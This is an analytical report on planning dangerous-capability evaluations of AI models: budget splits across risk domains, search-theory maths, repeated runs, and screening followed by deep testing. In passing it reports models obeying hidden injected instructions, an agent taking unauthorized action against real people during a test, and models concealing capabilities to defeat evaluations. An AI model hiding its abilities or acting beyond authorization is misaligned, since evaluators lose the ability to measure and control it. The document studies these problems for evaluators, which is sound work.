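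The benchmarks may also measure more than one ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which looks for a few dimensions that explain most of the variation in scores. It found one large general dimension and a second of borderline significance. Models that score high on the second are good at agent tasks and weak at vision and mathematics. If that dimension is real, a model could be better at cyberattack, which is largely agent work, than its general score suggests. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study of language models found three dimensions and another found only one. Part of the reason, according to the blog, is the choice of tests, because this kind of analysis needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities.

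Progress is less uniform on individual tasks. AISI reported in 2026 that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks. This is consistent with Epoch's finding, because a model can do worse on a fifth of tasks and still do much better overall. But an evaluator who tests each route to harm with only one or two tasks may happen to choose ones on which the new model got worse, and conclude that it is no more dangerous than the last one.

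Some of the 10–30% may be noise. AISI described the analysis as forthcoming and did not say how it had allowed for chance. Its cyber suite, for example, gives each model five attempts per task. If two models each solved a task half the time, the newer one would score lower in about 38% of comparisons by chance.

Even a strong correlation helps only in some cases. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model has a 10% chance of a dangerous biological capability and the same chance of a dangerous cyber capability, and that 70% of models with one have the other. If a thorough cyber test that detects the capability 90% of the time finds nothing, the biological risk falls to about 4%, compared with 7.2% after the light biology test in the earlier example. If only 30% of models with one capability had the other, the same cyber result would leave a biological risk of about 8%.

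But if the cyber test finds the capability, the chance of the biological one rises from 10% to 70%. Leading models have already taken control of AISI's simulated networks. So the more firmly people believe that capabilities rise together, the more reason these results give them to test biology.

### Risks that capability scores do not predict

Epoch's benchmarks measure what models can do by themselves. Many risks also depend on how well a person uses the model, which a model's score does not measure, as with the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Persuasion also depends on how people respond. AISI uses studies with human participants to find out what level of capability should cause concern, then tracks that level with cheaper automated tests. It says the human studies take too long to run in every domain.

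What a model tends to do also differs from what it can do, and good behaviour on one test may not carry over to another. Besides their survey, Li and colleagues collected results for 12 recent models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys hidden instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules under pressure to meet a target.

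The rankings did not agree. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 4% and 6% of the harmful tasks on AgentHarm, but on AgentDojo the hidden instructions succeeded essentially every time. Grok 4.20 completed 74% of the harmful tasks, the most of any model, yet it was the hardest to hijack on AgentDojo, where the hidden instructions succeeded 40% of the time. Li and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. They found 0.10, which is equivalent to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks, compared with Epoch's 0.73 for capabilities.

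The study is small, and its result could easily be due to chance. The overall figure rests on 11 models, because one could not finish AgentHarm. InjecAgent contributed almost nothing, since ten models scored zero on it. The perfect AgentDojo scores are also somewhat suspect. Li and colleagues argue that they show a real weakness because the pattern held across settings, but a setup fault common to all the settings could have produced the same pattern. The study therefore shows that we can't assume a model that refuses harmful requests will also resist hijacking, but it does not show that these behaviours are unrelated.

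The situation a model is in also changes its behaviour. Emmerson and colleagues rewrote each test item in several ways and also placed it in a simulated workplace, with documents, a conversation history and pressure to finish a task. Eight of the 18 models scored as safer in the workplace version than on the reworded questions, and ten scored as less safe. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 85 to 91 out of 100, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 69 to 52. Some of these differences may come from the rewriting. A human checker judged that 83% of a sample of 96 rewritten items still tested the original harm, but for manipulation only 67% did.

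Cyber tests score whether an agent reaches its goal, so they were a poor guide to the risk that agents would take unauthorized action against real people, as happened during one of AISI's own evaluations.

### When leaving a domain out makes sense

Few programmes can test everything, so some omissions are deliberate, for example when a domain has no credible route to harm. On Musheno's definition for CSIS, nothing in such a domain would count as a dangerous capability. Meta gave a reason of this kind, citing its threat modelling, when it limited its safety framework to cyber, chemical and biological risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Meta 25% for its coverage of known risks and criticised it for leaving out persuasion, loss of control and AI research, and for not explaining its choice of domains.

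A threat model can justify leaving a domain out, but only if outsiders can see the threat model. Its conclusion can also go out of date, because a route to harm that is impractical for a novice today may become practical with a better AI model. Open-ended red teaming, which starts from a broad goal, may find some of the routes that a threat model missed.

Another reason for leaving a domain out is that someone else already covers it. AISI said in 2024 that it favoured areas where its work would not duplicate efforts elsewhere. This approach is sensible for a public body with a limited budget, but it reduces false assurance only if the other testers do the work and tell people what they found.

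The hardest case is a domain with a credible threat but no valid test, where a poor test may be worse than none. Prandi and colleagues warn that large counts of loosely related questions create a false sense of security, and Yu and colleagues say that concentrating on known risks can give people unwarranted confidence. Yu and colleagues also note that a better score on a stand-in measure need not mean less harm. For example, halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm it causes. Neither team concludes that evaluators should leave difficult domains untested. Prandi and colleagues want new benchmarks for the neglected capabilities, and Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to state what they leave out, which only 72 of the 210 did.

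An invalid test is worse than a light one. A clean result from a light test lowers the remaining risk a little, as the earlier Bayes example showed. An invalid test comes back clean whether or not the model has the capability, so its result does not lower the risk at all. It would be better to spend the money elsewhere and say plainly that nobody tested the domain.

Readers often misunderstand safety scores. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard of such scores. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not. The participants were a convenience sample reporting on their own understanding, so the numbers are only suggestive. But the researchers had designed the dashboard to make its assumptions visible, so a single figure in a company announcement would probably mislead more people.

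Evaluators who leave a domain out on purpose also need a way to compare its risk with that of the domains they keep. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that capability evaluations do not measure risk directly, and it recommends risk models that describe each route to harm and estimate its probability and severity.

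## How should a fixed budget be divided in theory?

To compare a domain that a programme leaves out with the ones it keeps, an evaluator needs numbers for both. A simple model shows which numbers matter most. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs for a real testing programme. The values below are round figures to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Six equal domains

Suppose an evaluator has 12 staff-months and six risk domains. In each domain, the AI model has a dangerous capability with probability p = 0.2, whatever it has in the others. If the capability exists, e months of work find it with probability

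1 − exp(−e/τ)

where τ (tau) is larger for domains that are harder to search. Here τ is 2 months. Two months of work then find an existing capability 63% of the time, four months 86% and six months 95%. Each month catches 39% of what the earlier months would have missed, so the gains shrink as the work goes on.

The expected number of missed capabilities is the sum of p·exp(−e/τ) over the six domains. With no testing, it is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. Spending two months on each domain reduces it to 0.44. Spending six months on each of two domains reduces it only to 0.82, of which 0.80 comes from the four untested domains. Under these assumptions, an even split always gives the lowest expected number, because the first month of testing in a domain is expected to find more than an extra month in a domain already tested.

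### Set-up time

That result assumes the first day of work is as productive as any other. In practice, evaluators write threat models, hire specialists and build test environments before they search for capabilities. Suppose this preparation takes the first 1.5 months in each domain, so that e months of work leave only e − 1.5 for searching.

| Domains tested | Months in each | Expected misses, no set-up time | Expected misses, 1.5 months of set-up |
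|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The even split goes from best to worst because preparation now takes nine of the 12 months. Testing three domains works best, but testing four is almost as good and testing two is not much worse. An evaluator could reasonably choose among these options on other grounds.

A quicker way to find the best number of domains is to calculate the return per month, which is the chance of finding a capability divided by the months spent, including set-up. Here the return is highest at about 3.5 months per domain. Twelve months contain about 3.4 shares of that size, so the best number must be three or four. *Modelling Sex Ratio and Numbers for Translocation in Meta-Population Management*, a mathematical paper in ecology, uses the same logic for sharing resources among individuals when small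 amounts achieve little.

Much of the set-up work can serve more than one model. If one round of preparation lasts for four models, each model's share is less than 0.4 months, and testing all six domains is again the best plan, with 0.53 expected misses against 0.56 for five domains. A permanent institute therefore has more reason to test many domains than a contractor hired to test one model. The saving is smaller in domains where threat models and test environments go out of date quickly. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) considers a similar question for companies that run many product experiments, which is whether to make a large one-off investment that lowers the fixed cost of later experiments.

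### What readers make of the untested domains

Counting expected misses treats a capability in an untested domain the same as one that a test overlooked. Ranking the plans by false assurance can give a different order, because false assurance depends on what people believe.

If every test comes back clean, Bayes' rule gives an 8.4% chance that the capability is present in a domain that received two months of work, and a 1.2% chance in one that received six months. Adding these chances over the tested domains gives 0.51 for the even split and 0.02 for the two-domain plan. This sum equals false assurance for a reader who takes "clean" to mean no risk.

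On this measure the two-domain plan looks about 20 times better, although it misses almost twice as many capabilities. But the measure is a bad guide on its own, because a programme that tested nothing would get the best possible score, zero. It also depends on readers treating the four untested domains as unknown. If they assume those domains are clean, each one adds its full 0.2 to the score.

| Domains tested | No set-up: untested read as unknown | No set-up: untested read as clean | With set-up: untested read as unknown | With set-up: untested read as clean |
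|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Without set-up time, the even split leaves less false assurance than the two-domain plan only when readers mistake more than about 60% of the untested domains for clean ones.

Once set-up time is counted, the even split is the worst plan for both kinds of reader, because two weeks of actual searching per domain barely lowers the risk yet produces six clean results. Careless readers would do slightly better with three domains than with two, and careful readers would do better with two.

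### Unequal domains

Real domains differ in how likely a capability is and how much harm it could do. If a is the probability of the capability multiplied by its severity, the evaluator wants to minimize the sum of a·exp(−e/τ) across domains.

The US Navy's wartime research group solved this problem when it worked out how to divide ships and aircraft between areas of sea where a German submarine might be. Koopman (1957), the last of three papers called *The Theory of Search*, set out the theory of how best to distribute search effort. Stone later collected and extended the results for targets that stay still. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) describes the theory as the backbone of the US Coast Guard's planning system for search and rescue.

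The rule follows from comparing what one more month would achieve in each place. An extra month in a domain that has already had e months lowers the expected harm by about (a/τ)·exp(−e/τ). If that figure is higher in cyber than in biology, moving a little effort from biology to cyber helps. The evaluator keeps moving effort until the figure is the same, λ (lambda), in every domain that gets any. Solving for e gives

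e = τ·ln(a/(τλ)), or zero if this is negative

and the size of the budget sets λ, since the months have to add up to the total.

Take three domains with τ = 2 and invented weights, where a is 0.4 for cyber, 0.2 for biology and 0.05 for persuasion. With a budget of six months, λ is about 0.032. Cyber gets 3.7 months, biology gets 2.3 and persuasion gets nothing. The remaining expected harm is 0.18, compared with 0.24 if each domain gets two months and 0.27 if cyber gets all six.

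After testing, cyber and biology each have 0.063 of expected harm left, while untested persuasion has 0.05. This comparison gives a rough check on real programmes. When domains are equally hard to search and set-up uses little of the budget, a programme should leave a domain out only if its whole risk is smaller than the risk that remains in each domain it tested. Persuasion would get some testing once the budget passed 6.9 months. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* reached a similar result for three programmes of product experiments. The best plan gave one of them nothing, but a much larger budget or different starting beliefs would have changed that.

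The rule also sets the order of work. The evaluator tests only cyber for 1.4 months, then divides effort equally between cyber and biology. Such a plan makes the best use of the time up to any point, even if a company withdraws access early. This no longer holds when domains need set-up work, because preparation alone produces no results.

The best split between easy and difficult domains depends on the size of the budget. Hong works through a search in which the target is equally likely to be in either of two locations, one of which takes twice as much effort to search. With a small budget, most of the effort goes to the easy location because it gives quicker results. As the budget grows, the easy location is soon almost exhausted, and the hard one eventually takes two-thirds of any additional effort. A programme with little money should therefore favour domains that are easy to search,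 but it should spend most of its budget on the difficult ones if that budget grows tenfold.

### Many tasks or many repeats

Evaluators face a similar choice inside a single test suite, because they can spend runs on more tasks or on repeating the same ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy*, use a standard formula for the uncertainty in a suite's average score, with N tasks and R runs of each:

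variance = (between-task variance + within-task variance ÷ R) ÷ N

Between-task variance measures how much the model's success rate differs from one task to another, and within-task variance how much its results differ when it repeats the same task. Suppose these are 0.15 and 0.10, and the budget allows 400 runs. Running 400 tasks once each gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) of 2.5 percentage points, while running 40 tasks ten times each gives 6.3 points. Even unlimited repeats of the 40 tasks would reduce it only to 6.1 points, because repeats do not change which 40 tasks are in the suite.

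Zhou and colleagues measured the two variances by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two different prompts. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repeats could narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%. These were short coding problems, run at a setting that limits the randomness of the model's answers, so results on long agent tasks could well vary more. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions, where asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a planned mix of questions, prompts and repeats.

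The case for more tasks weakens when tasks are expensive to write, as they usually are in specialist domains. Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of repeats is then

R* = √[(within-task variance × cost of a new task) ÷ (between-task variance × cost of a run)]

If a new cyber task costs $1,000 in expert time and each run costs $10, the variances above give an R* of about 8. With $50,000, an evaluator could write 49 tasks and run each once, giving a standard error of 7.1 points, or write 46 tasks and run each eight times, giving a standard error of 5.9 points.

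Repeats also show how reliable a score is. If a model always gives the same result on the same task, one run of each task measures its score exactly, but an evaluator who runs each task only once can't know that. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) suggest running every task once and repeating a random sample. They replayed recorded results from 880 coding tasks with a budget of 1,100 runs, which left 220 for second attempts. This gave narrower confidence intervals than choosing runs at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. An evaluator can also adapt the number of repeats to each task. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026), this cut the variance by 13–34% on average.

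All of this concerns the average score, which is often not what matters for a dangerous capability. An attacker who can try again needs a model that succeeds once. If a model succeeds at a task with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs and a 95% chance in 150 runs. As a rough rule, a 95% chance of seeing a rare success takes 3/q attempts, where q is the success rate per attempt. If all ten runs in a trial fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If each attempt costs $10, an attacker with a 2% success rate would need about $500 on average to succeed. In a study with five runs per task, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, a model with this success rate would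 fail all five runs 90% of the time, and the task would look like one it cannot do.

Repeats are worthwhile for this purpose only if the evaluator knows which tasks matter. Suppose the model has a 2% success rate on one task out of 400 and always fails the others, and nobody knows which task it is. Running every task once has a 2% chance of finding it. Running 40 randomly chosen tasks ten times each has a 1.8% chance, since the sample includes the right task only one time in ten. But if experts can name the two tasks that would matter most to an attacker, the evaluator can run each one 150 times and use the other 100 runs on 100 different tasks. The average score then has a standard error of 5 points, twice as large as before, but if the model has a 2% success rate on either important task, the evaluator has about a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

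### A published model of dangerous capability testing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a different choice, between testing for mild dangers and testing for severe ones. They place every test on a single scale of danger and assume that a model always fails tests above its true level. Each level has a test sensitivity rate, which describes how readily its tests detect a model that has reached that level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, which is a lower bound on the model's true level.

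The chance of missing a model that has crossed a danger threshold has the same form as in the earlier illustration. It is exp(−S), where S is the summed sensitivity of all the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. More sensitive tests reduce this chance, and so do tests at more levels, because each gives another opportunity to notice the crossing.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a danger scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. With a low but constant sensitivity, the chance of never noticing the crossing is just under 10%. Their figures are consistent with a rate of 0.5 per unit of danger, which gives exp(−0.5 × 5) = 0.08. They then let the rate drop to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The rate summed from level 5 to 10 falls from 2.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. A programme with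 four times the sensitivity up to level 6 misses only about 10% of crossings after the same cut. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, the chance of a miss can exceed 80% even for the more sensitive programme.

If evaluators spend the whole budget on tests for severe dangers, they get little warning as models approach the threshold, and they may take the lack of findings as a sign that it is far away. Bova and colleagues also write that if evaluators test only just beyond the level that current models have reached, their estimates fall further below the true level over time, because they choose each new test using an estimate that was already too low. They recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also argue against delay, since evaluators who start late must spend more in less time and know less about how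 fast the danger is growing.

This advice is plausible, but it comes from simulations with invented values. Bova and colleagues found that they could not easily work out the sensitivity rates from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (pursuing hidden goals by deception). Their model also assumes there are no false alarms and measures danger on one scale, so it cannot show how to divide money between cyber and biology. It is more useful for dividing money within a domain, where a programme might otherwise write plenty of tests for novice-level help and almost none for the help a state would want.

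### When the assumptions fail

All the calculations above need p and τ, and evaluators have to guess both. The optimal search plan is optimal only for the searcher's probabilities. Hong shows that another plan can have a better chance of finding the target where it really is, and argues that no plan can have the best chance there at every moment. Suppose the true weight of persuasion in the three-domain example were 0.4 and the evaluators had guessed 0.05. Their optimal plan would leave an expected harm of 0.53, while an even split would leave 0.37. The even split becomes the better plan once the true weight passes 0.15, three times the guess. So an evaluator whose probabilities could be off by a factor of three or more has good reason to spread the money more evenly than the formula suggests.

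Hong's theory also assumes that τ is known from physical laws or repeated testing, as it might be for a sonar set. If the true τ in the six-domain example were 4 months instead of 2, the risk left in each domain after a clean result would be 13% under the even split, not the 8% the evaluators would calculate. Under the two-domain plan it would be 5%, not 1%. With set-up time included, testing three domains would still be the best plan, but only slightly better than testing two. A wrong τ therefore affects the risk the evaluators report more than their choice of plan.

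The shape of the curve is also a guess. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) thought the exponential form fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks to using it for others. Returns on AISI's cyber tasks are roughly logarithmic, so they tail off much more slowly than an exponential curve. If the chance of finding a capability followed a similar curve, the best plan would divide effort roughly in proportion to a, and the largest risks would get more than they do under the exponential form. In the three-domain example, a logarithmic curve with a scale of half a month would give cyber 4.1 months, biology 1.8 and persuasion 0.1.

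The theory also assumes that searchers can divide their effort very finely, as INFORMS (2017), the professional society for operations research, points out in a history of the field. Testing programmes can divide tokens this finely but not virologists' work, so the rule is a better guide to spending on computing power than on specialists.

Dangerous capabilities may also occur together. At the extreme, a model has all six or none, so finding one reveals the rest. Without set-up time, the split would make no difference, because 12 months of searching would miss everything 0.25% of the time however the evaluator divided them. With set-up time, testing one domain would be clearly best, with a 0.5% chance of missing everything, compared with 22% for testing all six.

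Evidence from benchmarks supports part of this. *One Capability or Many* (2026) found that a single dimension explained 79% of the variation in scores on a set of benchmarks for leading models. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.04 between a coding benchmark and one for difficult general knowledge, although some of its correlations rest on as few as five models. In Epoch AI's data, the correlation between a single benchmark and the overall capability index ranges from 0.46 to 0.96. For tests of how safely agents behave, *Safety, or Just Capability* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.22 and no common factor. Concentrating the budget on one domain would therefore be risky.

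The assumption that enough testing will find any dangerous capability fails if a model hides its abilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model with a dangerous capability conceals it however long the test lasts. A domain with six months of clean testing would then have a 7.7% risk, not 1.2%, and more testing of the same kind could not bring it below 7%. Summed over the domains with clean results, false assurance rises from 0.02 to 0.15 for the two-domain plan and from 0.51 to 0.73 for the even split. The two-domain plan still has the lower figure, but its proportional advantage is much smaller. In that case, money spent on removing the concealment would do more good. Bova and colleagues expect deliberate underperformance to weaken tests most at high levels of danger, so the estimates may look accurate until models become very dangerous.

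An attacker who knows which routes the evaluators skipped can concentrate on those. *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) surveys the branch of search theory in which the target chooses where to hide, including the inspection games that analysts used from the 1960s to plan nuclear inspections. Suppose an attacker will exploit whichever of the six domains is least likely to be tested well. If the evaluators always test the same two domains, they never find the capability that the attacker uses. If they divide their effort evenly, they find it 63% of the time without set-up costs, but only 22% of the time with them. Choosing three of the six domains at random for each model raises the 22% to 36%, provided that the attacker cannot find out which three.

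## Can a cheap screen decide where to test deeply?

The plans in the previous section divide the budget before any results come in. Evaluators can instead run a screen, a cheap and mostly automated test, in many domains, and then test deeply wherever the results raise concern. This is the most common compromise between depth and coverage, and both AISI and OpenAI have published versions of it.

### How AISI and OpenAI decide to test further

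In October 2024, AISI described a three-tier pilot scheme that it hoped would fit rigorous testing into the short time before a model's release.

| Tier | What evaluators do | When they do it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | Automated tests across many areas | At the start, to spot possible concerns | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| 2. Standard | Manual elicitation for the particular model, new attack strategies, some expert red teaming | When tier 1 suggests a rise over the previous best models in a domain of concern | One to two weeks |
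| 3. Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes with uplift studies | After a large jump in capability or a worrying tier 2 result | Several weeks |

AISI acknowledged that the light tier has low accuracy and gives little confidence that the results show the most a model can do.

Each tier starts only after the previous one ends. Three days of light tests, a week of standard tests and three weeks of elevated tests add up to 31 days, without counting time to write reports between tiers. The US order of June 2026 asks companies for at most 30 days. An evaluator who already expects trouble in cyber therefore has good reason to start expert red teaming there on the first day.

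A rise in score over earlier models triggers tier 2, so slow growth could go unnoticed. Suppose evaluators test more deeply after a rise of 10 points, and each new model scores 4 points higher than the last. No single release triggers a deeper test, but after three releases the score has risen by 12 points. Evaluators could avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one they tested deeply.

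AISI called the tiers a work in progress and an ideal end state, and it may have changed its approach since. The tiers were based partly on the assumption that automated tests are light, which is certainly out of date. AISI counts agent tasks as automated tests, and some of these now run for many hours, as in Zero Energy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, first puts every model it covers through a set of "scalable evaluations". These are automated tests on stand-in tasks, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. "Deep dives" then gather more evidence through expert red teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

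The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides what happens next. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, ask for a deep dive, or conclude that the model lacks the capability. If the automated scores stayed below their thresholds, it may recommend no further action.

A fixed threshold catches slow growth that a comparison with the previous model would miss, but the result depends heavily on where OpenAI sets the threshold and how well it elicits the model's capabilities. The framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds. It also calls for tests with high recall, the share of real cases that a test catches, but gives no figure. It mentions periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, but doesn't specify how often.

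The first models OpenAI released under this version of the framework were o3 and o4-mini, and the group determined that neither reached the "High" danger level in any category. The framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so such a finding depends on the group's judgement as well as on the scores.

OpenAI is replacing the April 2025 text, though it was apparently still the published version in late November 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the rewrite in August. By 18 November, the company had added safety reviews at each stage of development and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Business Standard still described the framework that month as automated tests plus deeper expert assessments.

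OpenAI's response to early tests of its Astra model is an example of how a developer can act on high early results. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessment, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's top level, for cyber. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company did not wait to find out whether Astra had crossed the threshold before it paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

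The deeper tests took a little over three weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model was Critical. The case gives no evidence about how often a low score is wrong, because OpenAI tested further only after high scores.

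### Experiments on two-stage testing

Two studies from September 2026 measured how much a tester gains by using early results to choose where to look next. In the first, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 risky prompts to two small open models. They collected five responses to each prompt, then a separate set of 150, and counted a response as a failure if an automated grader judged it unsafe.

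| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that failed only in the deep run | 790 | 214 |

Five responses per prompt gave 28,470 in total, which was plenty for estimating the average. But five per prompt was too few to find every prompt that sometimes produces a failure, because five attempts will usually miss a failure that occurs only 2% of the time.

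Broadwater and Broadwater then tried to predict where the hidden failures were. They trained a program on the five-response results to estimate, from a prompt's wording and meaning, how likely it was to fail. They used it to score only prompts it had not trained on, then ranked those that had passed the first round. For Qwen, 41% of the top tenth failed in the deep run, compared with 16% of all the prompts that had passed the first round. Testing the top tenth deeply would find 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, while testing a random tenth would find 10%. A simpler method, ranking prompts by how closely they resembled ones that had already failed, did almost as well for Qwen.

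For Qwen, the screen plus this follow-up would need about 12% as many responses as the full deep run. It would find 972 of the 1,561 prompts that failed in either run, or 62%, compared with 49% for the screen alone.

The 10% baseline assumes that the tester picks prompts at random and gives each one 150 attempts. If the tester instead split the same follow-up budget equally among the remaining Qwen prompts, each would get about 15 more attempts. A prompt that fails 2% of the time would then have a 26% chance of failing at least once, which is about as good as the ranking. Targeting may therefore do little better than a slightly deeper screen, except for very rare failures.

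The number of hidden failures is also uncertain. When one author checked 200 responses, the grader agreed with him on 80%. Over 150 attempts per prompt, a grader that wrongly flagged one safe response in a thousand would mark 14% of safe prompts as failing. Gemma's total of 290 failing prompts, about 5% of the set, suggests that errors were rarer than that on its responses, but some of the hidden failures may still be grading errors.

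The second study, *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026), weighted failures by each scenario's impact score, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action. It used 70 airline customer-service scenarios and 824 recorded attempts by an agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The team replayed the recordings to compare ways of choosing which scenario to run next.

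The preferred method was Thompson sampling. For each scenario, it keeps a range of plausible failure rates, draws one at random, and multiplies it by the scenario's impact score. It then runs the scenario with the highest result and updates its range. Rarely run scenarios have wide ranges, so they sometimes score highest and are run again. The best version also used facts known in advance, such as whether a scenario involved a payment, to estimate how often it would fail.

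With 50 attempts, this method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that an ideal tester who knew all the outcomes could have found. Splitting the attempts evenly among scenarios found 25%. Most of the gain came from simple steps, since a rule that mostly returned to scenarios with high failure rates found 67%, and adding the impact scores raised that to 82%. With 700 attempts, an even split found 81% and the adaptive methods found nearly 100%.

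These percentages include repeated failures of the same scenario. The ideal tester's score at 50 attempts was 250, which is 50 failures with an impact of 5 each. Even allocation used its 50 attempts on 50 different scenarios, while an adaptive method could score well by repeatedly running a few scenarios that produced severe failures. That may suit a company that wants to know how often its agent makes serious mistakes. For a dangerous capability, the first success on a task matters most, so the advantage of adaptive testing would probably be smaller.

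An older approach called active testing also divides runs unevenly, but usually to estimate an average score with few runs. Broadwater and Broadwater cite Kossen and colleagues (2021) for the basic method and several later versions for language models. One of these versions uses Neyman allocation, a standard rule from survey statistics that divides runs among groups of tasks in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its results. Suppose a suite has two groups of 100 tasks, and the model succeeds half the time on one and 2% of the time on the other. The standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.14, so the first group gets 78% of the runs. This split gives the most precise estimate of the average score, but a dangerous capability evaluation may need to find the rare successes in the second group.

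Both September studies looked for failures on existing test items, and neither tested for dangerous capabilities. They therefore cannot show whether a screen would detect a capability that none of its items test. The ranking methods also need some early failures to learn from. If a biology screen records no successes, the methods give the evaluator no basis for choosing which biology task to try next.

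### How the screen's mistakes carry through

A deep test can only find a capability if the screen sends the evaluator to look for it. Suppose the screen catches 60% of real dangerous capabilities and the deep test catches 95% of those it examines. Together they catch

0.60 × 0.95 = 57%

They miss 43%, and 40 of those 43 percentage points are cases that never reach the deep test. A perfect deep test would raise the share caught only to 60%, but a screen that caught 80% would raise it to 76%.

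The screen also affects how much a clean result means. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that there is a 10% chance the model has the capability in a given domain. Suppose also that the screen wrongly raises concern in 20% of domains where the model lacks it. After a low screen score, the chance that the model has the capability is still 5.3%. If the screen raises concern and the deep test then finds nothing, the chance falls to 1.6%. The remaining risk is therefore more than three times as high in domains the screen cleared as in domains it flagged and the deep test cleared.

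A public summary can easily hide this difference. The statement "We screened ten domains, investigated the concerns and found no dangerous capability" is true of both groups. A reader who assumes that every domain had the deep test would put the risk at about 0.6% in each. The average risk after this procedure is 4.6%, so the reader would underestimate the risk in each domain by 4 percentage points on average.

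The screen may still be worthwhile. With ten domains, screening each one takes half a week of work and each deep test takes four weeks, roughly in line with AISI's estimates. The screen flags 2.4 domains on average, so screening all ten and testing the flagged ones deeply takes 14.6 weeks. Without a screen, the same effort would cover deep tests in 3.65 randomly chosen domains and find only 35% of the capabilities. The screen is no longer worthwhile if it catches less than about a third of the capabilities.

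That calculation assumes that deep testing can move to whichever domain raises concern, but specialists cannot switch domains. To follow up a high score in any of ten domains, a programme needs experts available in all ten, even though it expects to use them in only two or three.

### When a low score can rule out a domain

The risk that remains after a low score depends on how likely the capability was to begin with. A screen that catches 60% of real capabilities leaves a 5.3% risk in a domain that started at 10%, but only about 1% in one that started at 2%. To reduce the risk from 10% to 1%, the screen would need to catch about 93% of real capabilities. A low score may therefore be enough to drop a domain that experts already thought unlikely to be dangerous, but they should plan a deep test in the domains that worry them most, whatever the screen shows.

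A low score is also stronger evidence for ruling out a domain when the screening tasks are easier than the dangerous task and test skills that it requires. A model that cannot repair a short program, for example, is unlikely to write a new attack on a hardened browser. AISI notes that tests with a bar below the level of concern may be poor substitutes for deeper ones. A high score on such tests is therefore not proof of danger, as the laboratory trial with novices showed.

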